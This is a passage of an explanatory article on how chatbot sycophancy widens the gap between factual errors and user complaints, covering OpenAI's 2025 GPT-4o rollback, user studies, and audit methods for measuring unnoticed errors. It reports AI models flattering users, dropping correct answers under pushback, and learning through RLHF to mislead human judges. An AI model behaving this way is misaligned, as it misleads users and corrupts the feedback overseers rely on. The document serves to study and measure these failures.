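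These percentages are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. On a fixed set of difficult messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145, gpt-5-main 0.052 and gpt-5-thinking 0.040. Each answer received a score for how sycophantic it was, so 0.145 does not necessarily mean that 14.5% of answers were sycophantic.

Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. The figure doesn't cover requests for other things, such as facts or code. It may also include replies with no false statements, such as uncritical support for a plan to quit a job.

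Both companies' figures measure sycophancy, not factual errors, and an answer can have either problem without the other. In OpenAI's results, sycophancy fell by about 70% between GPT-4o and gpt-5-main, while the share of false claims fell by 26%.

### What a neutral test misses

Suppose that 10% of the questions people ask a chatbot are leading, and that its error rate is 4% on neutral questions and 24% on leading ones. (All three numbers are invented.)

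| Type of question | Share of questions | Error rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 4% | 3.6% |
| Leading | 10% | 24% | 2.4% |
| All | 100% | | 6.0% |

A test made up only of neutral questions would show an error rate of 4%, while users would get wrong answers 6% of the time. Leading questions would be a tenth of the total but account for 40% of the errors. The test could also miss an increase in errors on leading questions. If a new model got 3% of neutral questions and 33% of leading ones wrong, the test would show a quarter fewer errors, although the overall rate would still be 6%.

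The 24% error rate is an average across users who are right and users who are wrong. If half of the leading questions stated a correct belief and the chatbot got only 2% of those wrong, it would have to get 46% of the others wrong to average 24%.

Sycophancy may not explain the whole 20-point difference either. People may be more likely to state false beliefs about widely misunderstood subjects, and chatbots may do worse on those subjects however the question is worded. If the chatbot would have got 10% of the leading questions wrong even if they had been worded neutrally, sycophancy would add 1.4 points to the overall error rate, not 2.

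An error rate measured on a random sample of production traffic includes the errors that sycophancy causes, because the sample contains leading questions in their natural proportion, but it doesn't show how many of the errors those are. A developer could find out by rewriting the sample's leading questions neutrally and comparing the errors in the answers to both versions. Identifying the leading questions would also show what share of real questions are leading, which none of these studies measured.

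## How sycophancy changes what users notice and report

A chatbot that agrees with its users too readily makes more errors, but it doesn't necessarily draw more complaints. An error that confirms what someone believes gives them no reason to check it. A user who thinks the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899 will probably move on if the chatbot agrees, whereas an answer of 1879, also wrong, might surprise them. Sycophancy can also increase complaints, because a chatbot that drops a correct answer at the first objection looks unreliable and some people dislike flattery.

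### More errors, few of them noticed

In the example of the chatbot with an error rate of 4% on neutral questions and 24% on leading ones, a tenth of all questions were leading. Suppose that users notice 25% of the errors on neutral questions but only 5% of those on leading questions. (These rates are invented too.)

| Type of question | Share of questions | Error rate | Share of errors noticed | Noticed errors, as a share of all answers |
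|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 4% | 25% | 0.90% |
| Leading | 10% | 24% | 5% | 0.12% |
| All | 100% | 6% | 17% | 1.02% |

Without sycophancy, if the chatbot got 4% of all questions wrong and users noticed 25% of those errors, they would notice errors in 1.00% of answers. Sycophancy therefore raises the number of errors by half but the number users notice by only 2%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that users notice 5% of the errors on leading questions. If they noticed 25%, as they do on other questions, noticed errors would rise to 1.5% of answers, in proportion to total errors. If they noticed less than about 4%, noticed errors would fall. They would also fall if the leading questions were harder to begin with. For example, if the chatbot would get 10% of them wrong even when worded neutrally, sycophancy would raise errors from 4.6% to 6% of answers and lower noticed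 errors from 1.15% to 1.02%.

No study seems to have directly measured how often users notice errors that confirm their beliefs, but a small experiment suggests that people can easily miss them.

### Debugging with an agreeable chatbot

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to fix two programs, one that predicted people's incomes and one that predicted the quality of wine. The researchers had planted four errors in each. Participants had 10 to 15 minutes per program and used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one and a less sycophantic chatbot for the other. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1, but the researchers instructed the highly sycophantic one to validate the user's ideas even when they were wrong.

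The researchers scored each program on a scale where 0% was the faulty version and 100% was a version with every error fixed. Participants improved their programs by an average of 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. They brought mistaken ideas to both chatbots at similar rates. With the sycophantic chatbot, they spent about 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice that confirmed a mistaken idea, compared with 3% with the less sycophantic one.

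Participants also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot shifted their mistaken beliefs toward the truth, while the sycophantic one had no significant effect. Most of the difference was in participants' confidence, since the number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the chatbots.

Only seven of the 24 participants described a difference related to sycophancy. Another five noticed something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 noticed no difference at all. Their ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly, although a study of 24 people could miss a modest difference. They felt their programs had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, but some blamed themselves for the worse result. One thought they had asked the sycophantic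 chatbot uninformed questions, and users who believe that have little reason to complain about the answers.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary sycophancy. The researchers encouraged participants to state their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with. They also gave the system the solutions to the tasks so it could identify mistaken ideas. Most chatbots don't have this help when they correct a user.

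### Corrections that users take for errors

Users can complain about a chatbot because it correctly contradicted them. One participant in Bo and colleagues' study believed that a program was not overfitting, or learning its training examples too closely. The less sycophantic chatbot correctly said that it was. The participant ignored the chatbot's advice and later gave it a low reliability rating because of that advice. This rating counts as a false alarm in the complaints equation, and a sycophantic chatbot would have avoided it by agreeing with the participant.

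To extend the example to complaints, suppose that half of the leading questions state a false belief. The sycophantic chatbot would then get 46% of those questions wrong, as calculated earlier. Suppose also that users reject 10% of correct answers that contradict their false belief and 1% of all other correct answers, and that they report 2% of the errors they perceive.

| Per million answers | Without sycophancy | With sycophancy |
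|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Real errors that users notice | 10,000 | 10,200 |
| Corrections that users reject | 4,800 | 2,700 |
| Other correct answers that users reject | 9,120 | 9,130 |
| All perceived errors | 23,920 | 22,030 |
| Complaints | 478 | 441 |

The sycophantic chatbot makes 50% more errors but gets 8% fewer complaints. A developer who saw only the complaints would conclude that it was slightly more accurate.

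### How people rate agreement

The largest experiments on users' reactions to sycophancy concern personal advice, not facts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 1,604 people in two experiments. In one, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, and read an AI reply that either took that person's side or did not. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

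In both experiments, participants rated the quality of the agreeable replies 9% higher and were 13% more willing to use the same model again for similar questions. Their trust in it was 6% to 9% higher. They also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. The version that Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026 adds a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. In that experiment, telling participants that a reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to how much it changed their judgment of the dispute.

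People did not seem to recognise the agreeable chatbot as biased. They described it in words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the other chatbot. But in the live experiment, the researchers had told the other chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified, so it was not neutral either. Some of the gap in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism more than a liking for agreement.

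These results may not carry over to factual questions. Someone given the wrong train time will find out at the station, whereas a dispute with a friend has no correct answer to check against. When users never check a fact, such as the date of a battle, they may react more like the participants in these experiments.

Ratings of real conversations show a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* examined users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of Claude. Conversations that could have weakened users' grip on reality or independence of judgment had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which a user's view of reality actually seemed to have become distorted. The share was well below average where the distortion affected users' value judgments or actions, perhaps because those users were more likely to see that something had gone wrong. These categories are much broader than factual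 errors.

### Approval without accuracy

If people approve of wrong answers, training on their approval could make errors harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two small models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of preference training described earlier. One model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with a limit of three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with a limit of ten minutes per program.

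The models became hardly any more accurate after training, but people approved of their work more often. They also accepted more wrong answers.

| Task and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general preferences from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
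| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The story model's invented evidence became more convincing and its arguments more consistent. The programs became harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the few simple tests the students wrote. This is persuasion rather than agreement with the user's belief, but it also reduces complaints, because the noticing rate d falls while the error rate stays about the same.

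A later paper by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, casts serious doubt on whether ordinary training has this effect. They found that the original code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that scored the answers during training was not given the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

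Chandna and colleagues repeated only the version with general preferences, and did not repeat the tests with people. The original code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they did not retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues' figures still show that people can accept more wrong answers from a model whose training rewards persuasion, but they are weak evidence that this happens when the training also gives the model a fair chance to be right. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they note that training on users' feedback has already caused such problems in real products.

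### Admitting errors that never happened

Sycophancy increases complaints when a chatbot abandons a correct answer. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, gets "Canberra" and replies that it must be Sydney. If the chatbot apologises and agrees, the apology seems to confirm that the first answer was wrong. The user may flag that answer or tell a friend that the chatbot can't even get capitals right. They would then be reporting a correct answer as an error and missing the chatbot's real error, which was agreeing that the capital is Sydney.

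In the earlier example of users who challenge answers, the chatbot gives up 30% of the correct answers they dispute and corrects 60% of the wrong ones. With the worked example's error, noticing and false alarm rates, a million answers would lead to 6,000 justified admissions of error and 2,850 false ones, so about a third of all admissions would be false. If the noticing and false alarm rates instead came from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, the share would be 86%. A developer who counted every chatbot apology as an error could therefore badly overestimate the error rate.

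Users who know nothing about a subject can still notice a problem when a chatbot changes its answer twice. If it says Australia's capital is Canberra, then Sydney, then Canberra again after an "are you sure?", at least one answer must be wrong. Two people can also find inconsistent answers by comparing their conversations. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites research in which models supported either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose perspective they received. Either person alone might be satisfied, but both would have reason to doubt the chatbot if they saw each other's conversations.

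When Bo and colleagues asked their 24 participants about chatbots outside the experiment, 12 recalled a chatbot giving inconsistent answers to agree with them. Three associated an upbeat, agreeable tone with poor answers, and one said, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude". Two other participants found a friendly tone encouraging. Distrust of a cheerful tone could raise both the noticing rate d and the false alarm rate f, because correct answers can also have a cheerful tone.

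These are recollections, and there seem to be no experiments that measure how false admissions affect complaints. So the size of this upward effect is even less certain than the size of the downward one.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known complaints about sycophancy were about its tone. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, users complained that the model had become fawning. VentureBeat (2025) reported that it praised almost any idea, however impractical or harmful.

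OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update as a combination of several changes, including ones to memory, newer data and the use of feedback, that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believed that the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

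The tests before release missed the problem for several reasons:

- OpenAI's standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy.
- In an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like the update.
- Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing.

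OpenAI released the update despite testers' unease because the signals from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

The company spent the next two days monitoring early use and feedback. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI thanked everyone who had spoken up. Complaints clearly contributed to the reversal, but OpenAI did not say how many it received or how much weight it gave them relative to its own checks.

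User feedback therefore helped both to cause the problem and to reveal it. A thumbs-up rates one answer, and a single compliment can be pleasant, but people may recognise it as flattery only after receiving many or seeing others get the same praise for worse ideas. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

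The episode provides little evidence about factual errors. OpenAI said the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, but it gave no error rates for the two versions. If complaints rose that weekend, they could have risen without any change in the error rate, p. An update that agreed with more false beliefs but used less effusive language might have stayed in place much longer.

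### Training and choosing models by user ratings

In the example of rejected corrections, users rejected 10% of correct answers that contradicted their false beliefs but noticed only 5% of the errors on leading questions. If they pressed thumbs-down on everything they thought was wrong, the correct answers would get a thumbs-down twice as often as the wrong ones. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would be rewarding errors, even if every user had rated honestly.

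According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, light training toward a score makes a model more sycophantic if answers that endorse a false belief score higher, on average, than answers that don't. With heavier training, a few agreeable answers with extremely high scores can have the same effect, even if corrections score higher on average.

The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed before training. Suppose it endorses a certain false belief in a share a of its answers, and training gives those answers w times as much weight as the others. The new share is

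a × w / (a × w + 1 − a).

If biased ratings double the odds that a model agrees with a user, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree 33% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree about 2% of the time. Biased ratings therefore do the most harm on questions where the model's answers already vary, and many users probably can't tell whether the answers to those questions are right.

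Developers can create the same bias without training on ratings if they use ratings to choose between finished models. If the two chatbots in the complaints table were compared in an A/B test, the one with 50% more errors would win. A larger test would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Developers also can't use ratings to check whether training on ratings has gone wrong, because an error that users don't notice gets a good score in both training and evaluation.

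One remedy is to change the score used in training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep training from making a model more sycophantic. In practice, the developer would have to work out which of users' beliefs are false, since penalizing all agreement would also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination and deception as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination tests more to track progress than to block releases. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That may help with flattery, which people tire of, but users can stay satisfied for years with a factual error, such as a wrong date, if nobody corrects it.

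## Evidence that tells the explanations apart

Either a rise or a fall in complaints would fit all five explanations of the gap between errors and complaints. Other evidence can distinguish the explanations because they predict different results.

| Explanation | Random audit of answers | Check of flagged answers | Neutral rewording of leading questions | Change to a more accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
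| Errors are common | High error rate on most kinds of question | Most flags are right | Little change | Errors and complaints both fall |
| Errors are rare but use is vast | Low error rate | Many flags may be wrong, even if users judge well | Little change | Complaints depend on the number of answers as well as the error rate |
| Errors fall on certain questions, models or users | Very uneven error rates behind the average | Flags cluster where the errors do | Little change | Complaints fall mostly where the new model improved |
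| Users misjudge answers | Any error rate | Many flags are wrong, or users leave many errors unflagged | Little change | Complaints and errors move separately |
| Sycophancy | More errors on leading questions | Few flags on errors that agree with the user, more on correct answers that contradict them | Errors fall | If the new model is also less sycophantic, errors fall more than complaints |

A check of only the answers that users flag as wrong is easy to misread, because a larger share of flags are mistaken when errors are rare. If users flag 20% of errors and 0.1% of correct answers, 91% of their flags are justified when 5% of answers contain errors, but only 17% are when 0.1% do. A low share of justified flags can therefore mean either that errors are rare or that users judge poorly, and only checking unflagged answers as well can show which.

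### Auditing flagged and unflagged answers

In a two-stage audit, a developer splits all the answers from one period into those that users flagged as factually wrong and the rest. Graders check both groups in the same way, without knowing which group an answer came from. They can usually check every flagged answer, but only a random sample of the others. The table shows an invented example.

| Group | Answers | Checked | Wrong, of those checked | Estimated errors in the group |
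|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 99,800 | 1,000 | 40 | 3,992 |
| All | 100,000 | 1,200 | | 4,112 |

The error rate is about 4.1%. Users flagged only 2.9% of the errors, but 60% of their flags were right. A simple random sample of 1,200 answers would have given a similar error rate, but users would have flagged only two or three of them, too few to estimate how often flags are right.

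In the complaints equation, 2.9% is d × r, the noticing rate times the reporting rate. Users also flagged 80 of about 95,900 correct answers, so f × r is 0.083%. If users report both kinds of perceived error equally often, d is about 35 times f. The audit doesn't show how many users noticed an error and didn't report it, so d can't be calculated from the audit alone. For example, d would be 29% if r were 10%, and 58% if r were 5%.

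The sample of unflagged answers has to be large. In the invented case, the 95% confidence interval for the total runs from about 2,900 to 5,300 errors. *RealCompanion* (2026), which describes a test built from long-running real conversations, includes a small check of this kind, although a language model raised the flags and the items checked were the test's own reference material. Reading by hand confirmed a defect in 34 of 40 flagged items and found none in 50 unflagged ones. However, 50 clean items are compatible with a defect rate of up to 7%. Among 99,800 unflagged answers, a 7% error rate would mean about 7,000 errors.

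Most answers that users don't flag are correct, so an automated grader's false alarms would inflate the count of errors among them, and the developer would need human checks to correct that count. The graders should also record which statement the user objected to. Otherwise, a user who wrongly disputed a date would seem to have been right if the answer also misspelled a name.

No chatbot developer appears to have published both halves of such an audit. OpenAI's tests and the one by Hong and colleagues both start from answers that users disliked. Medical researchers have come much closer. Doctors reviewed 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals and found 498 adverse events (injuries caused by care and not by the illness). In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) searched the hospitals' complaints, legal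 claims and staff incident reports for the same events and found only 18, or 3.6%.

Of the patients in the Dutch sample who had a report on file, only 4.6% had a matching adverse event. The other reports weren't necessarily mistaken, since patients also complain about how doctors speak to them, and staff report near misses. A thumbs-down button that collects every kind of dissatisfaction would produce a similarly low figure, so the audit needs flags specifically about facts. The sample also deliberately included many patients who died in hospital, so its results don't describe typical patients.

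### Rewording leading questions

An audit can show that answers to leading questions have a high error rate, but not whether the wording or the subject causes the errors. To find out, a developer can take a random sample of leading questions from its traffic, rewrite each one neutrally and ask the same model both versions. For example, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, didn't it?" becomes "When did the Eiffel Tower open?"

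Suppose the model gets 120 of 500 leading questions wrong as users asked them and 50 wrong after rewording, with 40 of them wrong both ways. The original wording then caused 80 errors and prevented 10, adding a net 70 errors, or 14 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points. The errors on the 10% of questions that the model gets wrong after rewording suggest that the subjects are difficult, rather than that the wording misled it.

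Several studies have done parts of this. Liu and colleagues worked in the other direction, adding a false belief to neutral questions derived from real searches. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, varied how users' messages to a chatbot were phrased. It found much more sycophancy when users made statements than when they asked questions, and more still when users sounded certain or wrote from an "I" perspective. Turning statements into questions before the model answered reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. Rewording can therefore have a large effect on sycophancy, but the study didn't measure factual errors in a random sample of traffic.

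The result can depend on how the neutral version of a question is worded. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) describes a test of 106 language models with phrases that invite agreement. With one neutral question as the baseline, most of the models seemed to resist users who sought agreement. With another, agreement and resistance were about balanced across the same models. The developer should therefore write several neutral versions of each question and check that they give similar error rates. The models also gave in more to a tentative "maybe?" than to a confident "right?", so a test that used only one leading phrase could miss much of the problem. Using real leading questions avoids this.

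Rewording can also change what the user is asking. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), a study of health questions in real chatbot conversations, contrasts "Will this drug work for my condition?" with a question about which drug would be best. The second question is neutral but needs a different answer. A neutral question closer to the first would be "Does this drug work for my condition, or not?"

Rewording a prompt to remove a belief also removes information, so a drop in errors does not necessarily mean that the model had been trying to please the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports that models still adopted claims from a prompt when they were no longer acting directly as the user's assistant. Removing a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

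### Planting errors in answers

Researchers can directly measure how often people notice errors by planting some in a chatbot's answers. Participants have to agree beforehand to receive some wrong answers, and the researchers should correct every error afterwards. If researchers also ask participants what they believe before showing them an answer, they can test whether people miss errors that match their beliefs. The Eiffel Tower's opening date, 1889, gives four useful cases.

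| Participant believes | Chatbot answers | What a rejection of the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 1899 | Noticing an error that confirms a belief |
| 1899 | 1879 | Noticing an error that contradicts a belief |
| 1899 | 1889 | Rejecting a correction |
| 1889 | 1889 | Rejecting a correct answer that confirms a belief |

Participants who believe 1899 should get one of the first three answers at random, so that researchers can attribute a difference between the groups to the answer and not to the kind of person who holds the belief. About 50 planted errors of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap assumed earlier, where users noticed 25% of ordinary errors but 5% of those on leading questions. For the same chance of detecting a gap between 25% and 20%, researchers would need about 1,100 of each.

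Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, describe a way to make the errors. They had a language model alter good answers to 500 difficult questions as little as possible, in one of four ways: swapping cause and effect, dropping a crucial detail, replacing a name, or reversing a logical condition. People checked 64 of the altered answers and agreed that 92% were wrong. The method worked less well for creative writing, where 59% of the altered answers were clearly wrong. A language model also wrote the users' complaints, so the study doesn't measure which errors people notice.

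*ChatBench* (2025) has the opposite limitation. Real people used a chatbot to answer questions with known answers, and the researchers counted how often someone answered correctly even though the chatbot's last answer was wrong. But the chatbot made these errors on its own, so the researchers could not control whether an error agreed with a participant's belief.

Evidence from ordinary conversations suggests that users' beliefs matter a good deal. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examines WildChat conversations in which a chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed a view the user had stated. A language model judged whether the chatbot was right and whether the user's next message disputed what it had said. The table covers 1,777 conversations in which the user replied, and compares real users with GPT-6 Luna, a language model that continued the same conversations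 in the user's role.

| Chatbot's response | Real users who objected when it was right | Real users who objected when it was wrong | Simulated users who objected when it was right | Simulated users who objected when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged the user's view | 19.3% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 48.8% |
| Endorsed the user's view | 7.2% | 12.2% | 16.2% | 58.1% |

Real users objected more often when a chatbot correctly challenged them (19.3%) than when it endorsed a wrong view (12.2%). This matches the assumption behind the invented complaints table, that a sycophantic chatbot makes more errors but draws fewer complaints.

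The evidence has several weaknesses. The responses were not randomly assigned, many of the views were probably not simple facts, and two language models agreed only moderately on which positions were correct. Huang also selected unusually clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8% to 10% of users objected, so the pattern could be weaker or absent with ordinary challenges.

The simulated users objected mostly when the chatbot was wrong, and sometimes corrected the view they were supposed to hold. This would make them a poor replacement for people in an experiment with planted errors. Two Claude models were closer to real users in how much a challenge affected them, but they objected far more often overall.

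Planted errors can still mislead researchers about how often users notice errors. People who know that some answers are wrong will look harder, especially if errors are frequent. To keep errors to 5% of answers, researchers who plant 100 errors need to show 2,000 answers. The planted errors should also resemble the chatbot's natural ones, because a reversed condition in a computer program may be much easier to spot than a slightly wrong date.

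### Comparing errors and complaints before and after a new model

The release of a new model is a natural experiment because it changes the error rate and perhaps the tone. The developer audits a random sample of answers before and after the release, using the same grader and human checks, and counts complaints per million answers over the same periods. If complaints fall along with errors, real errors probably caused many of the complaints. If errors fall but complaints don't, most complaints may be false alarms, or users may have become better at noticing errors.

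Complaints can also change because of something outside the chatbot, such as a news story about invented court cases. A comparison group that keeps the old model helps account for this. Suppose complaints from users who get the new model fall from 400 to 380 per million answers, while complaints from users who keep the old one rise from 400 to 500. Without the new model, the first group's complaints would presumably have risen to 500 too, so the new model reduced them by 24%, not 5%. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. It works best if the developer assigns users to the groups at random.

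Users may also start asking harder questions. The developer can measure the effect of this by running the new model on the old prompts. If the error rate falls from 5% to 3% on the old prompts but only to 4% in live traffic, the one-point difference comes mostly from a change in what people ask. The audits also have to be large enough to detect a change in the error rate. Detecting a fall from 5% to 2.5% with 80% probability takes about 900 answers before and 900 after, while detecting a fall from 5% to 4% takes about 6,700 each time.

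The comparison should also keep the model's settings the same. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on flagged conversations were especially large when the models did little reasoning. If the share of answers written with little reasoning changed with the release, the change in the average would reflect both the new model and the different mix of settings.

Reporting habits can change a great deal over a longer period. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), checked whether hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems had recorded the harm that reviewers found. According to TechTarget, the systems had missed 49% of these events, compared with 86% in a 2012 report. If the amount of harm had stayed the same, recorded events would have risen from 14 to 51 per 100 harm events, and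 a reader who saw only the records might have concluded that hospitals had become over three times as dangerous.

One solution is a continuous audit. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) compared staff's voluntary reports with a review of 20 randomly chosen records every month from 2009 to 2012. A chatbot audit would need far more than 20 answers a month, but it would give the developer a baseline for every release, including those that nobody expected to cause trouble. No developer seems to have published a before-and-after comparison of audited errors and complaints, and OpenAI did not publish one when it withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o.

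### Linking surveys to conversations

Surveys of what users think and audits of what they received usually cover different people. A developer or researcher can instead ask consenting users whether their chatbot made a factual error in the past week, then check those users' conversations from that week. The table shows invented results for 1,000 people.

| Audit of the person's answers | Said they had seen an error | Said they had not | Total |
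|---|---|---|---|
| At least one error | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| No errors | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| All | 130 | 870 | 1,000 |

In a survey alone, 13% of users would say they had seen an error, although 30% had received one. More than half of those who said they had seen an error had not received any. The linked data would also show whether errors were concentrated among a few heavy users or on one subject, which an average could hide.

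PRISM already links a survey to its participants' conversations, but it was not designed to make this comparison. Its main open-ended question was how people wanted a chatbot to behave. In the analysis by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 49% of respondents asked for truthfulness, but they meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources or expert support, while others wanted unpopular views. Answers to a survey that asks only whether a chatbot was "wrong" may therefore reflect disagreements about what counts as true. It would be better to ask respondents for an example and check it.

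People also forget small errors and may count one they saw in the news. If 1,000 people each received 50 answers in a week, having humans check every answer would cost more than $4 million, at the $85 per answer implied by Niwa and colleagues' costs. Checking only five answers per person would be cheaper, but it would miss most of the errors and put many people in the wrong row of the table.

In a cheaper version, when the audit finds an error, the researcher asks the user whether they noticed it and, if so, why they didn't report it. This would separate the noticing rate from the reporting rate, which a two-stage audit can't do. HHS OIG similarly asked hospitals about harm they had not recorded. In many cases, staff had not considered the event to be harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. The question can make a user doubt the answer, so researchers should also ask about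 some correct answers.

### Estimating unseen errors from two channels

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, can in principle estimate errors that nobody reported. It needs two channels, such as thumbs-down flags and typed corrections, and someone has to confirm that the reported errors are real and match up those that appear in both. The estimate is

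total errors ≈ A × B / M,

where A and B are the numbers of real errors found through each channel and M is the number found through both. If flags caught 120 errors, typed corrections caught 75 and 10 appeared in both, the estimate would be 900. The reasoning is that typed corrections caught 10 of the 120 flagged errors, or one in twelve. If they caught the same share of all errors, the 75 they found must be a twelfth of the total.

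This works only if an error found in one channel is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Obvious errors are more likely to turn up in both. Suppose there are 400 obvious errors, of which each channel catches 25%, and 3,600 subtle ones, of which each catches 1%. Each channel finds 136 errors, and about 25 appear in both, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives a total of about 730 instead of 4,000, because the overlap among obvious errors makes it look as though the two channels have found a much larger share of all errors than they have.

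Errors that no user notices are an extreme case, because they can't appear in either channel. Suppose there are N errors, that users notice a share d of them, and that they flag a share a of the noticed errors and type corrections to a share b, independently. Then A is Nda, B is Ndb and M is Ndab, so

A × B / M = Nd.

Even under ideal conditions, the method estimates how many errors users noticed, not how many the chatbot made. Combined with an audit, it could still help estimate the share of errors that users notice. If the audit found 4,112 errors and the overlap between the two channels gave an estimate of 900 noticed errors, that share would be about 22%.

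The estimate can also be too high, because someone who has just typed a correction may not bother to press the button, which makes the overlap too small. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) describes the more favourable case of two inspectors who examine the same products independently. A chatbot's answer usually has only one reader, but a random audit would serve as the second inspection because it doesn't depend on what the user noticed.

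The Dutch hospital study allows a rough test of the formula against a known total. Staff had reported 10 of the 498 adverse events and patients had reported 9, with one event in both groups. The formula gives 10 × 9 / 1 = 90, less than a fifth of the number the record review found. But one overlapping event is weak evidence, because there would have been about a one-in-six chance of at least one overlap even if staff and patients had reported events independently. With two overlapping events the estimate would have been 45, and with none the formula would have given no estimate.

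### What outsiders can do with public logs

Developers hold the traffic and the flags, and can assign users to models at random. Only they, or an auditor they let in, can practically compare complaints before and after a release, or button presses with typed corrections. They can also break results down in ways that others can't. For example, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic reported a sycophancy rate of 9% for personal guidance overall, but 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality.

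Outsiders can run a version of the two-stage audit on WildChat or a similar collection, using typed objections in place of flags. They would check a sample of answers that users disputed and a sample of the rest. Objections are hard to detect, and the language model that Huang used caught only about 45% of the disagreements in a separate public dataset. Missed objections would not bias the estimated number of errors, because the audit samples both groups, but they would understate the share of errors that users disputed.

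Many typed objections aren't about errors either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to sort negative feedback from public conversations, and it classified only 47.9% as feedback that would apply to anyone who asked the same question. The rest included personal preferences, such as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. People agreed with 86% of the model's decisions in a sample of 165.

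Neutral rewording is probably the easiest test for outside researchers, since they can take leading questions from public logs and ask current models both versions. The age of the original answers would not affect the results, but a model reached through a programming interface may lack the public chatbot's instructions, memory and search tools. For planted errors and linked surveys, researchers can recruit their own participants and ask them to share their chat histories.

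Developers could answer much of the question without releasing any conversations. For a given month, they would need to publish the number of answers, the number of flags for factual errors, the share of those flags that were right, and the error rate in a random sample of unflagged answers.
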